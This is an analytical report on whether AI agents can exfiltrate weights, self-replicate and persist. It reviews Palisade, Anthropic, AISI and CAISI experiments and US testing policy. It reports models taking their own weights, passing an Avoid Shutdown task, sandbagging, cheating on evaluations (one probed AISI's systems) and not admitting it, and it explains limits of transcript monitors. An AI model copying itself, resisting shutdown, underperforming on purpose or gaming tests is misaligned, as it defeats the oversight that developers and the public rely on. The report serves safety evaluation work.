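Without any security, exfiltrating a model would only require copying a large file, which takes time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which the largest model that agents copied took up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 16 minutes. The leading closed models are probably much bigger. Nolan mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. At two bytes per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would take up 10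 terabytes and need about 22 hours to copy over the same connection, giving the developer most of a day to notice and stop the transfer.

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. These machines mostly need to send out text, which takes up very little space. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly 17 billion words, ten terabytes of weights would take 100 days to copy out. A 60-gigabyte model would take less than a day, so the limit protects large models much better than small ones.

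Encryption makes the weights file useless to anyone without the key. The developer's machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the key must exist somewhere in the developer's systems. But the developer can keep it away from any machine where an agent can run commands. An agent would then have to break into a second, better-protected system, and a failed attempt might set off an alarm.

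An agent that a customer runs on a laptop would have to get into the developer's systems before it could attempt any of this, but one that the developer uses internally, for example to write software, would start much closer to the weights.

In some experiments, models took their own weights quite often, but these experiments didn't test whether the models could defeat serious security around the weights. Air and colleagues cite one that tested whether a model would try to take its weights. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, took them in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

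### Making a copy that can copy itself

A copy in the Recursive Replication tasks has to run model weights and an agent script, then do the same task itself.

Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine can be difficult even for experienced programmers. The software has to match the machine's chips and operating system, and the model has to fit in memory. The agent also has to connect the script to the model and pass on its instructions. If the agent makes a mistake anywhere, the copy may fail to start, or may start but be unable to do anything useful.

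The second generation is a harder test than the first because the first copy works on a machine that the original agent prepared, while the original agent works on one that the testers prepared with the right tools and clear instructions. If the original agent forgot to install a tool, the copy may answer questions well but be unable to set up another machine. If the original agent left something out of the instructions, the copy may not know that it is supposed to replicate. A test that ended as soon as the first copy answered a question would count both cases as successes.

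The copy may also be less capable than the original. If an agent runs on a powerful closed model but can only obtain a smaller model's weights, its copy will have the smaller model's abilities and might not be able to repeat the task.

Even if every copy is as capable as the original, failures add up over generations. Suppose each agent gets one try at making a copy and succeeds 60% of the time. The chain will reach a second generation 36% of the time and a third 22% of the time. An agent can improve these odds by trying several machines. For the number of copies to keep growing, each copy has to make more than one copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each machine would have to try more than ten machines.

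Later generations can also do better if earlier ones pass on what they learned. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Models did poorly on these tasks in AISI's 2025 tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found the same weakness in the five top-scoring models in the third quarter of that year. AISI describes copying and persistence as the later stages of self-replication, so an agent could complete the early stages and still fail at these.

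### Keeping the copies running

A copy that starts successfully can still fail later, because computers restart, programs crash and disks fill up. A robust deployment has to recover from these failures without help. If there are many copies, they need to coordinate so that they don't all do the same work and the loss of one machine doesn't stop the others. They also have to keep their access to the machines when passwords change, owners update their software and cloud companies close accounts with unpaid bills, and they have to cope with people trying to remove them.

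AISI found that models struggled "to set up robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch". Starting from scratch probably matters here, because an agent without a defined interface to follow has to work out for itself which failures to plan for. If it misses one, the copy that would have to fix the problem may stop running before the mistake shows.

The Command & Control tasks remove some of this difficulty by giving the agent a fixed specification for the system it has to build. A model that passed would have shown that it could do the demanding software engineering needed to carry out someone else's plan, but not that it could come up with a good plan itself.

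Persistence is also hard to test because it takes time. Testers can switch off a machine and see whether the agent's system recovers, but they can't easily tell from a short test whether the system would survive six months while its owners, cloud companies and the police were looking for it.

However, replication might continue even if no single copy lasted long. If copies would double every three days without interference, defenders would have to remove half of them every three days just to keep their number about the same. In Palisade's experiment, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. An AI agent might be easier to spot than a typical intruder, since it moves very large files and makes heavy use of expensive chips, although many companies do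 both in their ordinary AI work. An inability argument that relied on poor persistence would therefore also have to show that copies could not spread faster than people removed them.

### Palisade's test on vulnerable servers

Palisade's experiment with deliberately vulnerable servers mostly tested copying. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later.

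The table shows which steps account for the improvement. It gives the share of runs that reached each point, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the model | Copy answered requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
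| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

All three models almost always got into the server, which had a single, fairly easy weakness and no other defences. The older models failed afterwards, when they had to move the weights and get the copied model working. This fits AISI's finding that copying was a bottleneck in 2025, and suggests that it had become a much smaller one by early 2026.

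Counting refusals as failures lowers some of the scores. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, so its success rate falls from 81% to 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so its rate falls from 33% to 15%.

The 81% figure also covers only the first generation of copies. Claude couldn't reach its own weights, so it copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose files the researchers had already put on the starting machine. The experiment therefore didn't test whether Claude could take its own weights. To continue the chain, the Qwen copy would have had to break into the next server itself, and Qwen was much worse at the task than Opus 4.6.

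Air and colleagues tested later generations only with Qwen. It copied itself to the first server in 19% of runs. Those copies then attacked a second server and succeeded 9% of the time, and the next generation succeeded 6% of the time. The servers had different weaknesses, which may explain part of the decline. The later generations took control of their targets in more than 90% of runs, compared with 64% for the first generation, but then failed more often at copying themselves. At these rates, a later copy would have to attack between 11 and 16 similar servers, on average, to produce one new copy.

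In a run across four countries, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies. In some of Palisade's runs, agents worked out unprompted that they could download the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the starting machine.

Real servers would be harder to take over. Palisade gave the agents the name of each target, and the targets contained login details that real web applications rarely expose. The machines also needed powerful chips and enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding and breaking into such machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet released self-copying malware in the wild that runs a language model on the machines it infects. Experts who spoke to Live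 Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about agents spreading on their own.

### Anthropic's warning about household devices

In research from October 2026, Anthropic examined whether models could spread without powerful machines. In one experiment, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about one word every three or four seconds. If setting up a new copy required 100,000 tokens, the model would need about three days just to write them, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such copies would take days to double in number. The researchers divided up the model themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. So the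 experiment shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model together, but not that an agent could install one on them.

The same article reports an estimate of how much computing power such a network could have. At its peak, the Kimwolf network included more than 2 million hijacked TV boxes, routers and similar devices. If each copy of the model ran on 15 devices, a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. This is tiny by the standards of an AI company, but it would be spread across a huge number of homes.

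In a separate experiment, an agent had to spread through eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate self-replication. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that they had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the research a reminder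 to watch for capability thresholds.

The objection about instructions is correct, but it doesn't count against a test of ability, and AISI and Palisade also told their agents what to do. The missing login is a real limitation, which Anthropic's researchers acknowledged by describing their result as an upper bound on real-world success.

Kurtzer was also right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense. The Dispute Index notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a different model on them, with 8 billion parameters. Switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread, since models of that size couldn't complete the whole process. The experiment therefore had a central off switch, which Anthropic warned that a real replicator would lack. For the warning to come true, a model small enough to run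 on the devices would have to become about as good at this task as GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 could be a concern on larger machines even if small models don't improve. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to Opus 4.6's, which succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs. An agent built on GLM-5.2 could skip weight exfiltration but would still have to find machines big enough to run the model.

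The Anthropic and Palisade results are relevant to the copying bottleneck that AISI identified, but neither involved taking weights from a developer that was protecting them. They also provide little evidence about persistence. Palisade stopped its longest chain after three copies and less than three hours. Anthropic's trials measured how many machines the agent reached but didn't measure how long the copies would have survived on them.

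## How the scores changed from 2023 to 2025 and what can distort them

The best score on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These figures are still the main public evidence of how quickly models acquired the skills. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but a score can be too low because a model refused or gave up, or too high because the task was easier than its real-world equivalent or the model cheated.

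### The rise on 11 task families

Each score is an average success rate on 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 AISI had tested two closed models that succeeded more than 60% of the time. The 11 families cover all four capabilities, but AISI doesn't list them or explain why it left out the other nine. If the nine are harder, the average across all 20 would be lower. For example, a model that averaged 60% on the 11 families and 20% on the rest would average 42% overall. The identity check that every model failed in AISI's earlier tests could be in either group.

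AISI ran each task only ten times per model, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a task would, through luck, score at most 30% or at least 70% on it about a third of the time. Averaging over many tasks evens out most of this variation. AISI calculates its error bars from how much a model's success rate varies between tasks. If 11 task scores had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error of their average would be 35/√11, or about 11 points. An error of that size could easily explain a 5-point gap between two models, but it couldn't explain a rise from 5% to 60%.

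The speed of the rise is less certain than its size, because AISI plots each model at its original release date but tested later versions of some models released before 2025. AISI notes that it may therefore have underestimated the pace of improvement, presumably because the later versions were better than the originals.

Models also improved at other long computer tasks over this period. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person more than an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. This suggests that much of the rise on RepliBench came from models becoming better agents in general. If so, developers would find it hard to improve their coding agents without also improving the skills that replication requires.

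Both models that scored above 60% were closed. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. If the gap was similar for replication skills, an open model would have reached 60% by around early 2026. Open models don't need to steal their own weights to replicate, because those weights are already public.

### The scores for each capability

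AISI also published the highest score for each capability in the third quarter of 2025.

| Capability | Highest score |
| --- | --- |
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining compute and money | 84% |
| Replicating onto compute | 46% |
| Persistence | 70% |

In its summary, AISI said that the best models were strongest at obtaining compute and money but struggled with copying and persistence. The 46% score for copying fits this description, but the 70% for persistence fits less well. A likely explanation is that only one model scored 70% and the other four in the comparison did much worse.

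The 80% for obtaining weights is also surprisingly high, since AISI had reported in April that models struggled with the more realistic defences. Models may have improved since then. The tasks also use security of varying strength, so a model could get a high average by getting past nearly all the simple defences and only a few realistic ones.

The four highest scores may belong to different models, so they don't necessarily describe what any one agent could do.

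### How an average can hide a bottleneck

An agent's average score across the steps of replication can be much higher than its chance of completing all of them. In an invented example, an agent scores 95% on obtaining compute, 80% on obtaining weights, 35% on copying and 30% on persistence, for an average of 60%. If it gets one try at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.30, or about 8%.

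Another agent could score 60% on every step and have the same average, but its chance of completing all four would be 13%. A third could score 100%, 100%, 40% and 0%, which also averages 60%, but it would never complete all four.

The average is also misleading about which improvements matter. If the first agent's score for obtaining compute rose from 95% to 100%, its chance of completing all four steps would increase from 8.0% to 8.4%. If its persistence score rose from 30% to 35% instead, the average would go up by the same amount, but its chance of success would increase to 9.3%.

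Retries change the result much more. If the first agent could try each step up to ten times without anyone noticing, and the attempts were independent, its chance of completing all four would be about 96%. A bottleneck therefore offers much less protection when an agent can fail and try again. An agent with the same scores could almost always fail or almost always succeed, depending on how many attempts it gets.

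Multiplying AISI's four highest scores gives about 22%, compared with an average of 70%. The 22% figure is not an estimate of how likely any model was to replicate, because each score is an average over tasks of different difficulty and AISI tests the steps separately.

### When a model can do a task but doesn't

The scores measure what models did, which may be less than what they could do. AISI saw refusals, false claims and early stops in RepliBench. A false claim to have finished a task counts as a failure if the scoring software checks the result, but would count as a success if the software relied on the claim. If a model refuses because it has detected that the environment is simulated, the failure is little evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. Stopping early may reflect a real weakness or a need for better instructions.

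Refusals can lower a score substantially. If a model completes a task 90% of the time when it tries but refuses a third of the time, its success rate is 60%. Its pass@10 would still be close to 100%, because it would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. If it refused every time, both measures would be zero, and a reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model lacked the skill.

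AISI has measured how common these problems were in its cyber tests, which also use agents in a sandbox. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, about 95% of its messages were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether this model was able to solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

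Other models worked for a while and then gave up. One wrote a long message, addressed to "My dearest friend", that described the obstacle as insurmountable. Three models tended to write longer messages as a task went on, and used their tools less when they did.

The way AISI set up the agents may have caused some of the problems. Three of the older models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI thought that different instructions might have raised this. Two models hardly reasoned before acting, even though AISI had set their reasoning to "high". A limit on computing power can also lower a score by stopping an agent before it finishes. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limits in its tests changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

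These problems can affect the trend as well as individual scores. In the cyber study, the newest model from each developer hardly ever gave up, although one of them triggered its developer's usage-policy warnings in 31% of attempts. If RepliBench followed a similar pattern, part of the rise from 5% to 60% came from newer models giving up less often. That would still be an increase in risk, because an agent that gives up easily is unlikely to replicate.

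### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model hid a dangerous skill during testing, its developer might release it without the safeguards it needed. AISI looked for sandbagging in a sample of about 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found none.

Bloom and Cooney's *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* describes the review, which used transcripts from tests that AISI ran between January and March 2025. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each transcript three times and estimate each time how likely it was that the agent was deliberately underperforming. They used the middle estimate. Claude flagged 12 transcripts, which the researchers read and judged to be false alarms.

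The researchers also tried the method on about 100 transcripts they had created to test it. It caught 84% of the agents instructed to underperform. That figure applies to agents that write down what they are doing, because the instructions also required them to be explicit about the flaws they introduced and to leave notes about their strategy.

If the method catches 84% of cases and the sample was typical, finding none in 2,700 transcripts means that the true rate of openly mentioned underperformance was very probably below about one in 750. The review can't rule out a higher rate of underperformance that agents don't mention. It also covered only tests from early 2025, before AISI collected its third-quarter scores.

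Two other AISI experiments suggest that a review of transcripts could miss less obvious cases. In one, researchers told an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to do badly on a set of hacking challenges, and its success rate fell from 46% to 26%. Another model then read the transcripts and scored how suspicious each one was. It gave a deliberate failure a higher score than an honest attempt only 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 74% is a rough figure because there were only 17 deliberate failures, but Bloom and Cooney also give a good reason why agent tasks are hard to monitor. An agent can fail in many ways, so deliberate and honest mistakes can look alike.

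In the other experiment, a team had to identify which models in a set were underperforming on purpose. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had "very little success" with methods that used only a model's outputs, such as reading transcripts.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity did much better on the hacking challenges, ranking deliberate failures above honest attempts at least 97% of the time. But they require access to the model's internals, and developers usually give AISI only API access.

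The researchers who reviewed the 2,700 transcripts thought it unlikely that they had missed any sandbagging, partly because models were not reliable enough to hide it consistently. That assumption about models was reasonable in early 2025, but it is less likely to hold as they improve. By July 2026, AISI had found that models often broke the rules of a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

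### Tasks that are easier than the real thing

Simplified tasks can inflate scores. AISI warns that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real conditions, where delays, costs and trouble getting different systems to work together can cause problems. For example, a cloud company might take two days to approve an account or change its sign-up page halfway through an attempt. An agent in a sandbox can also succeed with a clumsy approach that a real company would notice and block.

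Scores can also rise because models master the easier versions of a task. The hardest versions better indicate what an agent could do outside the laboratory because they are closer to real conditions, but AISI has not published a trend for them.

### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without having the skill. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's search of its old test transcripts for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. For example, an agent might find the answer somewhere instead of working it out, or satisfy the scoring software without doing what the testers wanted.

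In CAISI's tests, some agents looked up published solutions to hacking challenges on the internet, and others found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. In another task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with data instead, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. CAISI found it in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% of runs on its internal test of known software flaws. CAISI may have missed some cases, so these figures are minimums. Attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking challenge, though none of the guesses was right.

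One RepliBench task requires an agent to create a virtual machine on a cloud service and connect to it. In at least one attempt, the agent created the machine, but its connection repeatedly timed out. It then explored its surroundings, found the files that simulated the web and identified the environment as a test. It searched those files for the answer but did not find it. Bloom and Cooney note that AISI had already seen models identify this task as a test. The timeouts may have lowered the score by preventing a genuine success, and the search could have raised it by producing a false one.

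More recent models cheat often enough to make testing difficult. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, which AISI ran 475 times each.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
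| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are much higher than CAISI's partly because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI also defined cheating more broadly, as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thought the rate depended heavily on how developers trained the models.

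In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI reported that the attempt did no damage.

Models that cheated didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either, though in some cases it showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then doing it anyway.

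Cheating probably had little effect on the 2025 RepliBench scores. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability tests and knows of no successful cheating in the results. Based on CAISI's figures, any cases AISI missed would probably have changed the scores by a few percentage points at most, compared with a rise of more than 55 points. Refusals could have lowered the scores by more than cheating raised them, since one model in the cyber study didn't engage with the task in nearly a third of its attempts. The 2025 scores are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well models could do these tasks, though they could still overstate how well the models would do in real conditions.

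Future scores may be harder to trust. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers may have less time for manual review if developers release models more quickly, and more capable models might cheat in ways that reviewers don't recognise.

### No published scores since the third quarter of 2025

AISI said in its first Trends Report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts included no second edition as of 25 November 2026.

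The published scores predate much stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November, based on METR's tests of public models, that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

If replication skills have also improved quickly, today's best models may score close to 100% on many of the 11 task families. RepliBench would then distinguish poorly between strong models, and testers would need harder tasks to find out which steps, if any, models still struggle with.

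## What United States government testers have measured

No US government body appears to have published a score for self-replication or for the set of skills it would take. The 2025 findings on obtaining compute, copying and persistence come only from AISI. US testers have published results on hacking, biology, software and machine learning, and some of these skills would help an agent replicate. They may also have unpublished results, since a 2026 executive order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber skills.

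In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested two models. One of the tests, run by the UK institute, produced the closest thing to a persistence score in a document that carries a US government name.

### The joint tests of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In November 2024, US AISI and its UK counterpart (UK AISI) published a summary of their test results, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. A month later they published another, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access before each model's release, and compared the results with those of models that were already public.

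US government testers measured cyber, biology and machine-learning engineering skills. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards and found that publicly known methods bypassed them in most cases. The table gives their results for cyber skills and machine learning.

| US test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
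| MLAgentBench (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The agents had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all about cryptography. According to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), none of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

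An agent could use hacking skill to get hold of computers or weights, but a Cybench challenge ends when the agent submits the hidden text. The agent doesn't have to keep its access or install anything on the machine. In Palisade Research's experiment, Claude Opus 4 usually failed at installing a copy.

The biology tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and have no bearing on whether an agent can copy itself.

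### MLAgentBench

In MLAgentBench, an agent gets a machine-learning problem and a basic solution, which it has to improve. One task is to train a program that identifies wildlife in undersea photographs. Another is to make a language model produce text faster.

The tasks use different measures of success, so US AISI converted each result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

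If the basic solution is right 60% of the time and the best human solution 90%, an agent that is right 75% of the time scores 50%. US AISI gave a score of zero to anything worse than the basic solution. Where it had no human results, it set the top of the scale at the best possible result.

On this scale, o1 averaged 48% and the best comparison model 49%, a tie given standard errors of 4 to 7 percentage points. When US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 scored 81% and the next-best model 78%.

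Larger gaps between scores can also be misleading. The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57% in November and 49% in December. US AISI had changed the set-up in between, from five attempts of up to 60 messages to ten attempts of up to 100. The drop may be due to that change, but it is also small enough to be chance.

A high score would mainly show that a model could help to develop AI, which is closer to self-improvement than to self-replication. The two overlap where an agent has to get machine-learning software running on a computer, and US AISI deliberately made that part easier. It left out four of the 13 tasks because they came with little or no starting code and would have required a lot of setup, and it installed common software packages in advance. These choices were sensible for a test of machine-learning skill, but they removed much of the work of building something from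 scratch, which models had difficulty with when AISI asked them to set up lasting copies.

Making a language model faster is probably the task most relevant to replication, since faster models are cheaper to run. o1 scored 41% on it in December, and no other model scored above 15%. This lead is weak evidence of greater skill, because the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on the same task in November and 3% in December.

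### Avoid Shutdown

The UK side of the o1 tests included a task family called Avoid Shutdown, from METR's private collection. The agent has to arrange for a program to write a particular value to a file after the testers shut the agent down. A simulated adversary may try to prevent this, for example by stopping programs that the agent started. In one version, the agent can't see the adversary's code. Human experts take 5 to 30 minutes.

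Each model had ten attempts at each of the 28 variants. The last column of the table shows what pass@10 would have been if the model had been equally likely to succeed on every variant.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@10 if all variants were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19% | 68% | 88% |
| o1 | 11% | 57% | 69% |
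| o1-preview | 2% | 21% | 18% |

If o1 had an 11% chance of success on each attempt at every variant, its pass@10 would be 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. Its pass@10 was 57%, which means it solved 16 variants instead of the expected 19. So o1's successes were somewhat concentrated in variants that were easier for it, and it failed all ten attempts at the other 12. Chance could explain part of this three-variant gap. The concentration is clearer for the newer Sonnet, which solved 20 variants when an even spread would have given about 25. The small difference for o1-preview is due to rounding.

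Extra attempts would therefore have helped these models less than the usual formula suggests. The models could succeed on some variants if they kept trying, but they may have had no workable approach to others.

All four models did worse on Avoid Shutdown than on any other software-engineering task in the set. They completed 72–82% of attempts at a group of simple server repairs that take a person about as long as Avoid Shutdown does. This is consistent with AISI's 2025 finding that persistence was one of the skills models had most trouble with.

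The task is less dramatic than its name suggests. The testers always shut the agent down, and only a small program survives. This program writes a value to a file and has no model weights or ability to make decisions. The agent is also following instructions, as in RepliBench. In a real case of self-replication, persistence would mean keeping a whole working copy running for much longer, against people who could change their methods.

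o1's score may also be too low. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and they had to adapt their agents to help it recover from errors. On another UK task, in which some of the tools are faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. The technical report makes no claims about how other versions of o1 would do.

Another UK task is somewhat relevant to obtaining resources. The agent must build a fake version of Anthropic's API that would trick customers into handing over their access keys. With a stolen key, copies of an agent's scaffold could call the model at someone else's expense. o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer Sonnet in six. The same Sonnet succeeded in only 20% of attempts in the November tests, so a result from a single task like this is a rough guide at best.

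### Persistence as future work

The US AISI and UK AISI technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed cyber skills that future US tests could cover, including the ability of a malicious system to persist within a network, move through it and evade detection. The o1 report listed persistence again a month later. UK testers considered writing malicious code that persists to be one of nine relevant cyber skills, but they didn't assess it for o1 either.

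US testers don't appear to have published such a test since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used two main cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack, and CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking challenges. The other capability tests covered software engineering, science and mathematics. None of these tests required an agent to copy a model, keep its access to a machine or pay for a server.

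The assessment still offers some evidence about whether an agent could replicate by taking over computers. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI used to check whether it would work on attacks of this kind. Refusals would offer little protection anyway, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove them.

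CAISI also reduced one of the distortions that affected AISI's scores, which was that refusals made models look less capable than they were. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models with some safeguards switched off, but the refusals that developers had trained into the models themselves remained.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of very powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Until NIST produced guidance on such testing, the results had to include any tests the company had done on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", biological weapons, and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The order defined the models it covered partly by the dangers they could pose, including the ability to evade human control through deception.

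The requirement applied only to tests that companies chose to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report. It initially covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than the largest known models of the time had used. Companies reported to the government, not to the public.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the US requirement. Three months later, AISI published RepliBench, a detailed public method for testing the skills.

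### From US AISI to CAISSI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk quoted Lutnick as saying that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The practical change seemed small at first. FedScoop reported that the center's main role still looked to be evaluating what AI systems could do and where they were vulnerable.

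In April 2026, one director of the centre held the post for only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

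The halt was partial, because CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. The report also included scores for several American models.

On 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name doesn't mean the centre tests a different kind of system.

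ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST serving as acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics worry this could lead the centre to alter or tone down its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

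If the centre had tested a leading model's ability to copy itself in the second half of 2026, the public might well not have heard about it. The lack of a published US score is therefore only weak evidence that nobody in the US government has measured that ability.

### The unpublished testing framework

Some of the government's testing now takes place outside the centre. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, told a small group of national security officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for up to 30 days of access to the model before the developer releases it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold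 and decides which models pass it. The article argues that this leaves no outsider to catch mistakes, and recommends bringing in independent research centres.

The White House finished the voluntary framework for these tests in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test hacking capabilities. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement reached with the group after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

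The framework might include tests of copying or persistence, since both can be part of a cyberattack, but nobody outside the government and the participating companies can easily check. A threshold based on hacking would probably still catch many of the models that are best at replicating, because models that are good at one kind of long computer task tend to be good at others. It could miss a model that was very good at renting computers but mediocre at breaking into them.

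### National security and loss of control

According to its NIST web page, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) will focus its evaluations of national security risks on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other jobs include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors in foreign models. The page doesn't mention self-replication or loss of control.

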